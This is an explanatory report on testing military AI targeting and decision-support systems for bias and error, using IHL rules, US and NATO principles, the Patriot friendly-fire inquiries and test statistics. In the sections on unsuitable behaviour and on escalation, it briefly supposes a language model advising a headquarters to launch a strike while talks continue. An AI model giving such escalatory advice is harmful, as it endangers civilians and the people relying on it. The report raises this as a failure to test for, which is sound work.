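# Screening military AI for bias and error, and keeping human control over the use of force

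## Military AI systems and the principles they are screened against

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, from scheduling repairs to choosing what to attack. Targeting draws the most scrutiny, because a mistake there can kill the wrong people. Several governments and NATO have therefore published responsible-AI principles, which are commitments about how they will build and use military AI. Screening covers the testing, bias checks, legal review and approval that a system must pass before a force fields it.

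Militaries use two kinds of systems in targeting. One is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its sensors and software search for matches to target profiles that people wrote in advance. A supervisor may be able to override it, but it functions without one. It does not need AI; *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some classifications include landmines.

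A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who make the decision. Armed forces have had such tools for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to follow how they get from input to output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, when in some cases the software seems to reduce the human role instead.

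### One target through the targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it deliberate when there is time to put the target in a plan, and dynamic when the target turns up too late for that. Sources divide the process differently. For dynamic targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine on the subject, lists the steps find, fix, track, target and engage, while Blanchard and Bruun condense several countries' doctrines into four broad phases. Across these versions, a target passes through roughly five steps: find, identify, decide, attack and assess.

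Suppose the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher, parked under trees at the edge of a village.

- **Find.** Drones and satellites send back more images than analysts can look through. A decision-support system filters them and flags a vehicle under the trees.
- **Identify.** The software compares the vehicle's outline with those of known launchers and returns a probability, say 85 per cent, that it is one. An analyst looks at the picture and agrees or disagrees.
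- **Decide.** The software ranks the launcher against other targets, estimates how many civilians are nearby and proposes a weapon. A commander approves the attack or refuses it.
- **Attack.** A crew fires. Software may track the truck in case it moves.
- **Assess.** Analysts, again with software, compare images from before and after the strike to see whether the launcher still works.

A decision-support system can thus affect every step, but only through what people see and choose. The Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, already covers several steps. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a given target and proposes angles of attack and munitions, and a commander can then choose a strike package by clicking on a screen.

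An autonomous weapon system is used much later in the targeting process. In the launcher case, a commander might decide in the morning to attack any launcher of this type within a certain area until dusk, and then release a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it detects a match and dives on it. The munition finds, identifies and attacks the truck in one unbroken sequence, without anyone having looked at that particular truck.

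That difference changes how a mistake causes harm. If the vehicle is really a timber lorry, the loitering munition will hit it unless something intervenes. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect.

The line between the two kinds of system is less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A switch moves the same hardware from one category to the other. Software can blur the line too. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that parts of the Palantir software behind Maven can be automated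 to the point where a human only approves the target and the system then links sensor to weapon.

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research centre. That is about one target every minute and a half, but many staff worked in parallel and some targets may have been planned long before, so we cannot tell from this average how long anyone spent on a given strike. Still, the pace makes concrete Blanchard and Bruun's worry that an operator who passively approves whatever the software recommends has in effect turned a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon. Testers therefore have to examine a system in the configuration, and at the speed, in which a force will actually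 use it.

### Three rules of international humanitarian law

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules govern attacks, and they bind every party to a conflict because they are customary as well as treaty law.

*Distinction* requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how software could lead a force to break this rule. If the training data characterised the enemy as groups of young men carrying weapons, the system may mark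 men as fighters when they are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration.

*Proportionality* prohibits an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A lawful attack may still kill civilians, and whether it is proportionate depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand. If the software estimates the number of villagers near the rocket launcher from mobile-phone activity, it will miss households without phones, and the commander will underestimate the civilian harm when weighing it against the advantage of destroying the launcher.

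*Precautions in attack* requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules. In the launcher case, that could mean sending a second drone to look more closely and cancelling the strike if the "launch tubes" turn out to be drainpipes. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) identifies this as the rule that bias is most likely to affect. A force can also breach it through negligence alone.

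A targeting system produces a false positive when it marks a person or object that is not a lawful target as one, as it did with the hunters, and a false negative when it misses a real target. SIPRI's report on bias excludes missed targets on the ground that they pose no humanitarian risk. A force in the field cannot ignore them, because a launcher that its software misses keeps firing at its troops. The uncounted villagers fit neither term, since nobody was looking for them as targets. Testers need to measure failures to count civilians separately, because such a failure can make a strike on a correctly identified target unlawful.

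### The American and NATO principles

The US Department of Defense adopted its five principles in February 2020. According to *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), they resulted from 15 months of work by the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, and apply to both combat and non-combat uses. The department now keeps that announcement in a historical collection, but this alone does not establish whether the principles are still binding in 2026. NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021. Its six principles closely follow the American ones, and NATO kept all six when it later revised the strategy.

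| Principle | US Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | What a tester has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | No separate principle | Development and use comply with national and international law, including IHL and human rights law as applicable | Whether a force can use the system for its planned task and still observe distinction, proportionality and precautions |
| Responsible (NATO: responsibility and accountability) | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI | The same judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Whether an identifiable person answers for each decision and has the information and time to make it |
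| Equitable (NATO: bias mitigation) | "Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias, in data sets as well as in applications | Whether the system makes more errors about some groups, objects or settings than about others |
| Traceable (NATO: explainability and traceability) | Relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and design are open to audit | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent | Whether an auditor can reconstruct why the system gave a particular output, and whether operators know its limits |
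| Reliable (NATO: reliability) | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing of safety, security and effectiveness across the life cycle | Much the same, with robustness in place of effectiveness, and certification procedures added | Whether the system stays within its error limits in every defined use, including in bad weather and under jamming |
| Governable (NATO: governability) | People can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour | The same, plus appropriate human-machine interaction | Whether operators notice that the system is misbehaving, and can stop it in time |

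The American list has no entry for lawfulness, but IHL binds American forces regardless. The bigger problem for testers is that neither list contains a number. "Appropriate" and "minimise" are compatible with almost any error rate, so someone has to turn each principle into a measurable limit before a system can fail a test. NATO also undertakes to assess risks or impacts before it deploys AI, but does not specify what level of risk would stop a deployment.

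### What screening looks for

Screening looks for three kinds of defect, and a system can be free of one while having another.

*Bias* is systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups, objects or settings than on others. The word can also be used neutrally, as when a weapon programmed to attack one model of tank is called "biased" towards that tank. Bias is objectionable when, for example, gaps in training data cause a system to recognise light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones. It can enter through the data, through a designer's assumptions (for instance, that people always surrender by raising both arms) or through changes after fielding. According to SIPRI's report, people with disabilities can go from about 16 per cent of a population in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict, so a system built on pre-war data may misjudge who is present. A good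 average score can hide bias. If a system detects 95 per cent of civilians overall but almost none of those in wheelchairs, only a separate count for wheelchair users will reveal the failure.

*Unreliable processing of information* means that the system makes errors regardless of who or what it is assessing. Fog may degrade the image, an enemy may have tampered with the training data, or conditions may differ from those in which the system was trained and tested, which engineers call distribution shift. A language model that summarises intelligence reports might omit the one sentence that mentions a school next to a launcher. As Blanchard and Bruun observe, AI tends to fail in ways that users find hard to predict or even notice, and some faults come to light only after serious harm. Testers look for this defect by varying the conditions and checking where performance drops.

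*Unsuitable behaviour* is harder to define. A system may have its facts right and treat every group alike but still recommend something its users would never want. For example, a language model consulted by a headquarters during a border standoff might propose a missile strike while the two governments are still talking. Each statement in its answer could be true, so it would pass an accuracy test. To catch the fault, testers have to run the model through simulated crises and judge its advice, for example by whether it escalates when a calmer option is available. The governability principles come closest to covering this defect because they refer to unintended behaviour, but they mainly provide for noticing it and switching the system off. They do not define acceptable behaviour, which a force has to set out in writing before testing starts.

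### The order of the steps

Screening begins with commanders, lawyers and engineers deciding what the system is for, where a force may use it, and how many errors of each kind they will tolerate. Testers then measure the system against those limits. Their results help designers plan human control, because they must know where the software tends to fail before they can decide what people should check. If it often confuses timber lorries with launchers, for example, a person needs the time and the images to tell them apart.

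Lawyers next review whether a force can use the system lawfully, and a senior official approves it, sends it back or rejects it. These steps overlap in practice. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, must assess the legality of a new weapon from the time they study and develop it, so lawyers should be involved early. After approval, the force monitors the system in use. Both sets of principles call for testing across the life cycle. When the fighting moves to terrain or a population that the tests did not cover, the earlier results are weak evidence of how the system will perform, and the force has to test again.

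## How a faulty system harms the force that uses it

A force that fields a targeting system without these checks endangers its own people as well as civilians. The system may fire on friendly aircraft, waste missiles on targets that do not exist, or miss the threat it is meant to stop. An enemy who learns of the flaw can exploit it. A mistaken shot during a crisis can widen a war, and any of these failures can make allies or the force's own public lose trust in it. Friendly fire is the easiest of these harms to study because official inquiries follow it. Some of the most detailed inquiries concern the American Patriot air-defence missile in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

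### The Patriot shoot-downs

A Patriot battery's computers classify the objects its radar tracks and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen. As MIT Technology Review explained, the system also exchanges coded signals with friendly planes, a check called identification friend or foe (IFF). In Iraq, the batteries were meant to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries had no general air-defence role but could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

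In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system displayed it to its crew as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the British board of inquiry found several faults behind that symbol. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the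 battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had little idea of who else was in the air. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. The battery was not in auto-fire mode, as Scharre notes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), and a person approved the launch. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

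Commanders then kept the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic launches, but on 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In Scharre's reconstruction, the screen showed a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but the battery was in auto-fire mode, in which "ready" meant it would fire. The operator had either forgotten this or never known it. The battery launched a missile, which may have hit the jet only because it was nearby.

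Other accounts differ on what the system got wrong. US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, also records that the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The accounts may be compatible. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If the ghost track came from radars following the F/A-18, the crews did mistake an aircraft for a missile.

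The Patriot did well as a defence against missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the batteries engaged all of them and certainly or probably destroyed each one. But the coalition also flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even a very rare error had many chances to occur. Hawley puts the two shoot-downs at 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements, a rate the Army found unacceptable. Ding's figure is 25 per cent because it includes a third incident, in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile, without killing anyone.

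The Army had known of both weaknesses. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that no one had fixed it. Crews had learned to react fast and trust the system, which made automation bias likely, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They were also out of practice at tracking aircraft, which an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) attributed to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

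Testing found the faults, but the results did not lead to a reliable repair or reach the operators. After the war the Army developed new software to address many of the deficiencies, and Patriot crews began to train on similar scenarios. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

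### A later case, and the loss of trust

IFF failed again in the Red Sea in December 2024. The US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier, destroying one and missing the other by a plane-length or two. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. According to the Navy's investigation, described in *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), the ship's IFF and the data link connecting ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The watch wrongly believed that both were working, and the jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators had just come on shift and did not know about the IFF fault.

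Automation was only part of the cause. In a summary printed in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blamed too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the carrier group. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. The case is better evidence about equipment that fails without its users knowing than about machines that choose targets.

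Such incidents also change how people behave. In 2003, pilots feared airspace that Patriots covered because the radars so often locked on to them. UPI (2003) reported that the F/A-18 pilot who died had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home. After the *Gettysburg* shoot-down, aircrew were angry that nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or taking responsibility for it, and accounts of the ejection appeared on social media. A pilot who distrusts friendly air defences may fly a longer route or, like the F-16 pilot, treat them as hostile.

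Harm to alliances is harder to show. The Tornado's loss killed two allied airmen, yet the British board praised the US Army's "excellent co-operation" with its inquiry, and nothing in the ministry's summary suggests a rift. Openness after the accident may have helped. Civilian deaths can do more damage to public support. The strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran drew attention to the American use of AI in targeting.

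### Missed threats and enemies who learn the flaw

The Patriot has also failed in the opposite direction, by missing a real threat. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew while the computer ran, so after long continuous use it could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Ding recounts that technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without a reboot. This mismatch between test assumptions and real use produced a false negative that hurt only the side that owned the system.

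False positives can also leave a force undefended. A battery that fires at false targets has fewer interceptors left for the next real missile, and an enemy may be able to cause these errors deliberately. Scharre lists three ways to do this: breaking into the system, feeding it false data, and exploiting its predictable behaviour, which he calls behavioural hacking. An enemy who knew the broad criteria that led the system to misidentify the Tornado could, without breaking into the system, fly a cheap drone along the same profile and draw a costly missile.

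Systems that learn from data can also make mistakes that look absurd to people. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers gave labels such as animal names, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, to pictures that looked to humans like static or wavy lines. Testers who try only plausible disguises will miss such inputs. A soldier given the coordinates of their own base as a target would probably query them, but a machine will flag them only if someone has built in that check.

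### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a computerised gun that swung wildly and emptied its magazines. The defence minister gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, all on manual. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left along the line and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second.

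A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same kind of failure had occurred in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s, had instead suspected software and a rushed upgrade. He told ITWeb soon after the accident that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials and that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. The board and the police later ruled out a software fault. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that Young still saw negligence but now pointed to missing end-stops, the physical blocks that should have kept the barrels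 from turning towards people.

The sheared pins are strong evidence for the board's account, and Young's trials had taken place a decade earlier. But Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* records that an opposition party was later still demanding that the government publish the report, so the dispute is hard for outsiders to settle. Because the gun was on manual and probably broke, the accident is a poor example of an autonomous weapon firing on its own side and a better argument for acceptance testing. The board wanted a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again, and working end-stops might have saved lives whichever part failed.

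### Why identical machines fail together

The 48 guns had ten sheared pins between them. A shared flaw is more dangerous in software, because every copy contains it. Scharre bases his argument on "damage potential", the harm a system can do after it goes wrong and before someone stops it. This grows with the size of the warhead, the rate of fire, the ammunition on board, the area the system can reach and the delay before a person steps in. He compares weapons that attack radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has picked. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for over two and a half hours but can hit only one target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

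A flaw can do more harm when many copies of a system are in use, because identical machines facing the same conditions could all fail in the same way at once. Scharre thinks the likely results include mass fratricide, in which a large number of weapons attack their own side. He thinks it very unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all err in the same way at once, since people tend to make different mistakes.

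An average error rate does not show whether errors occur independently or all at once. Suppose a force has 100 batteries, and each has a 1 per cent chance of firing at a friendly aircraft on any given day. The batteries might err independently, or they might share a single fault that has a 1 per cent chance each day of affecting all of them. The average error rate is the same in both cases.

| On a given day | Independent errors | One shared fault |
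|---|---|---|
| Average number of batteries that err | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none errs | About 37 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Chance that five or more err | About 0.3 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Chance that all 100 err | Effectively zero | 1 per cent |

The 37 per cent is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times. With independent errors, something goes wrong on nearly two days in three, so the force soon learns that it has a problem and usually loses one or two aircraft at a time. With the shared fault, it will most likely see no errors for weeks. But if the risk on each day is independent, the fault has about a 63 per cent chance of striking at least once in 100 days, and when it does, every battery fires. To find a shared fault, testers have to vary the conditions, because ten identical batteries that pass under the same conditions reveal little more than one does.

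Real fleets fall between the two columns because their batteries are in different places and detect different aircraft. Human approval should also break the link between one battery's errors and another's, and Scharre credits the Patriot's operators with preventing more shoot-downs. But his contrast between varied humans and uniform machines seems too sharp. According to Central Command, two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake about the same jet. Crews with the same training and the same false information can also make the same error.

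*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research organisation CNA, objects more generally that the commonly feared dangers of autonomy add little to the real risk of friendly fire or civilian deaths, partly because these fears ignore the larger process within which a military uses any weapon. The objection is fair when the fear is of a lone machine out of control, but it is less reassuring in the case of the Tornado, where the classification, the IFF check and the human decision were all parts of such a process and all failed in the same minute.

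### An attack that widens a war

Friendly fire is one form of what the US Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander did not intend to attack. Another is an attack on an enemy target at the wrong time, such as when a drone destroys a correctly identified radar during a crisis.

Scharre thinks reusable drones make this more likely than loitering munitions do. Nobody can recover a Harpy, a type of loitering munition, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A drone that returns to base can patrol during a crisis, and it may appeal to commanders because it risks no pilot and can react when the enemy jams its communications. If it is armed and needs no approval to fire, they may have let it decide whether to start a war. Software that only advises people can also raise the risk of war, for example a language model that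 recommends a strike in a simulated crisis.

His best-known example of a person slowing things down is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when an automated warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Petrov used general knowledge about how wars start, which the system lacked, to reason that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's job was to report attacks, not respond to them, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had believed the warning.

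Two automated systems can also provoke each other. In May 2010 trading programs helped drive the main American share index down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes, though the causes are still in dispute. Stock exchanges have since added circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre observes that nobody can impose such a halt on two armies.

### Racing, and the cost of waiting

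Despite these risks, a force may field a system before it is ready because it fears falling behind. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that being ahead of every rival does not make a country secure. He expects accidents and sabotage when many militaries adopt complex and opaque technologies in pursuit of superiority, and he doubts that a human in the loop will prevent them. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) adds that military operators are often newly trained 18-year-olds, or officers who change jobs too quickly to become experts.

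Scharre argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He adds that believing in one could still lead states to cut corners on testing and deploy systems that cause accidental escalation.

The cases above give more reason to worry about haste than about rivals. Ding notes that during earlier rounds of Patriot development, congressional auditors found that the Army had continued production despite major problems found in tests. He puts much of the blame on a development process in which operators give their views only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Young blamed South Africa's rushed upgrades on year-by-year funding. A force can rush without a foreign competitor, so an agreement between rivals to slow down would remove only some of the pressure.

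Delaying a system or its repair can also get soldiers killed. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, new precision weapons, stealth aircraft and sensor networks helped the coalition win the ground war of 1991 in 100 hours. The coalition would have fought without them if it had held them back for another decade of tests. Patriot would have stopped no missiles in 2003 if the Army had waited for a perfect IFF system before using it. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require largely automatic operation, even though this proved a poor match for Iraq. At Dhahran, soldiers died after a repair was finished but before it was installed.

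Dhahran, however, is an argument for faster repairs, not for fewer tests. Fielding a system early and fixing it later is also difficult because much of the system is hard to change by then. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats brittleness and vulnerability to enemies as design problems, and argues that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely set once it is in service. Ding offers a partial counterexample in the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force unit had developed it in short cycles with its users, and engineers patched it during the operation, which flew out more than 120,000 people. A scheduling error causes delays and sometimes deaths, but a planner can usually correct it before a plane takes off, which is not possible once a missile has been launched.

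A force under threat usually has options between full use now and none for years. It could field ten batteries instead of 100, require approval for every launch, and lift these limits as evidence comes in. A shared fault could then affect ten batteries at most. But the places the other 90 would have covered would stay undefended in the meantime, and commanders have to weigh that against the risk of a fault they have not yet found.

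## Setting error limits and testing against them

If a force plans to start with ten batteries and add more as evidence comes in, someone must first decide what the evidence has to show. The force therefore begins with a specification of the system's job, the conditions it will face and how often it may be wrong.

### Specifying the use

Take software that searches drone images for the rocket launcher near the village. Its specification might contain entries like these, with invented numbers:

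| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target types | Two named models of truck-mounted rocket launcher, parked or moving, with or without camouflage nets |
| Terrain | Farmland, woodland edges and villages, but not cities |
| Weather and light | Day and night, rain and light fog, but no snow on the ground |
| Area and duration | Ten by ten kilometres, for up to six hours after a commander activates the system |
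| Expected civilians | Up to 200 people and 50 vehicles, including tractors and timber lorries |
| Missed targets | At most 10 in every 100 launchers |
| False positives | At most 1 in every 1,000 other objects |
| Human comparison | No worse on either count than trained analysts who see the same images |

The conditions a specification excludes matter as much as those it includes. If it rules out snow, nobody has to test the system in snow, and a commander who uses it in snow has no evidence about how it will perform. Tolerable error also depends on the surroundings. In an interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on the American targeting programme Project Maven, points out that a miss at sea hits water, while a miss in a city hits civilians.

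American policy requires some of these entries for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a system to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or request an operator's input. Testers therefore have to check performance at the specification's limits as well as within them, for example by driving a dummy launcher out of the permitted area to see whether the munition stops pursuing it.

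The directive also defines failure broadly. Decoys, jamming and human error all count as causes, so a developer cannot excuse a wrong shot by blaming enemy countermeasures. But the directive sets no acceptable rate of unintended engagements. It calls for "acceptable levels" that still let the force carry out its mission, and leaves officials to set minimum thresholds. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable among the common problems. For example, "detects launchers reliably in all weathers" cannot be tested until someone puts numbers on "reliably" and "all".

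Those numbers can be compared with human performance. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent, cited Bloomberg's figures for Maven: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, and the software about 60 per cent. But if 1,000 tanks are spread across a set of images and analysts have time for only a tenth of the images, they will find about 84 tanks, while the software, which can process every image, will find about 600. Whether that makes the software worth using depends on how many other things it mistakes for tanks, which the two percentages do not measure.

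### False positives, missed targets and base rates

Recognition software usually scores each object and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets, including half-hidden ones, but also wrongly flags more lorries. Raising it has the opposite effect. The invented figures below show this trade-off for one program that examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are launchers.

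| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| 0.70 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.97 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% |

No row is right for every use. A force that is only deciding where to send a second drone might accept 0.70, because a wrong flag wastes only a short flight. For a loitering munition that attacks whatever it flags, even 0.97 would mean one attack in five hits something other than the intended target.

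The last column is low because launchers are rare. Engineers call the share of real targets among everything the system examines the base rate, and here it is 1 per cent. The share of flags that are correct follows from a short formula:

**correct share = (T × d) ÷ (T × d + N × f)**

T is the number of real targets, d is the fraction of them the system detects, N is the number of other objects, and f is the false-positive rate, the fraction of those objects the system wrongly flags.

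With 100 launchers, 9,900 other objects and 90 per cent detection, the system correctly flags 90 launchers. A false-positive rate of 5 per cent adds 495 wrong flags, so only 90 of 585 flags, or 15 per cent, are correct. At a rate of 1 per cent, there are 99 wrong flags and 48 per cent of all flags are correct. Reaching 1 per cent without losing detection requires better software, because raising the threshold on the software in the table would also cut detection to 70 per cent. For nine flags in ten to be correct at 90 per cent detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent, which is the basis for the limit in the specification.

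The share of flags that are correct also changes as the war goes on. Suppose the force destroys 90 of the launchers and the other 9,900 objects stay where they are. At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the same software now produces 9 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so fewer than 2 per cent are correct. A test of its detection and false-positive rates would give the same results as before, but an operator who learned to trust its flags in the first week would now be wrong to do so.

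Overall accuracy, the figure developers and journalists quote most, does not show any of this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. In the launcher case, software that never flags anything is 99 per cent accurate, while software that finds 90 launchers with a 5 per cent false-positive rate is 95 per cent accurate.

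The guidebook recommends two other measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, which is the correct share in the formula. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. Neither measure counts the objects that the system correctly left alone, so a force should also report the false-positive rate when those objects matter, as they must when they are civilians. The guidebook also warns against single scores that weight precision and recall equally, because commanders seldom value them equally.

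Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early days in Somalia. This figure describes precision, so it doesn't show whether the software was bad at recognising people and vehicles, or reasonably good at it but searching a landscape with few of them.

### How many trials a claim needs

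If testers show the software 50 lorries and it flags none, that is only weak evidence that its false-positive rate is zero. Software that wrongly flags 1 lorry in 100 would also flag none of the 50 about 60 per cent of the time.

Testers usually work out how many trials a system must complete without error before luck becomes an implausible explanation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent. This takes 299 error-free trials for an error rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent, or approximately three divided by the error rate.

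These minimums apply only if there are no failures. With one failure, testers need 473 trials, rather than 299, to support the 1 per cent claim. A plan that allows no failures also rejects good systems. Software with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. A force that can run only the minimum number of trials will often be left arguing about whether one failure was a fluke.

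The trials also have to match the claim. Pictures of lorries can reveal false positives but not misses, which require pictures of launchers. If the force wants the 1 per cent claim to hold separately in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, it needs 299 error-free trials in each, or 1,196 in total. It also needs 299 for each group, such as civilians in wheelchairs, for which it wants to make the same claim.

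Testers can easily collect many trials that are not independent. A drone that films one lorry for ten seconds may produce 300 frames, but these are closer to one trial than to 300. The lorry, light and background hardly change, so if the software gets the first frame right, it will probably get most of the rest right too.

Testers can estimate how much such repetition reduces the effective number of trials. For n images in groups of m similar ones, that number is roughly n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r), where r measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For example, a test might use 300 images, ten from each of 30 scenes. If r is 1, the images count as 30 trials, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. If r is 0.5, they count as about 55 trials, and a perfect score shows that the error rate is below about 5 per cent.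 Running the same images through the software again does not increase the effective number of trials.

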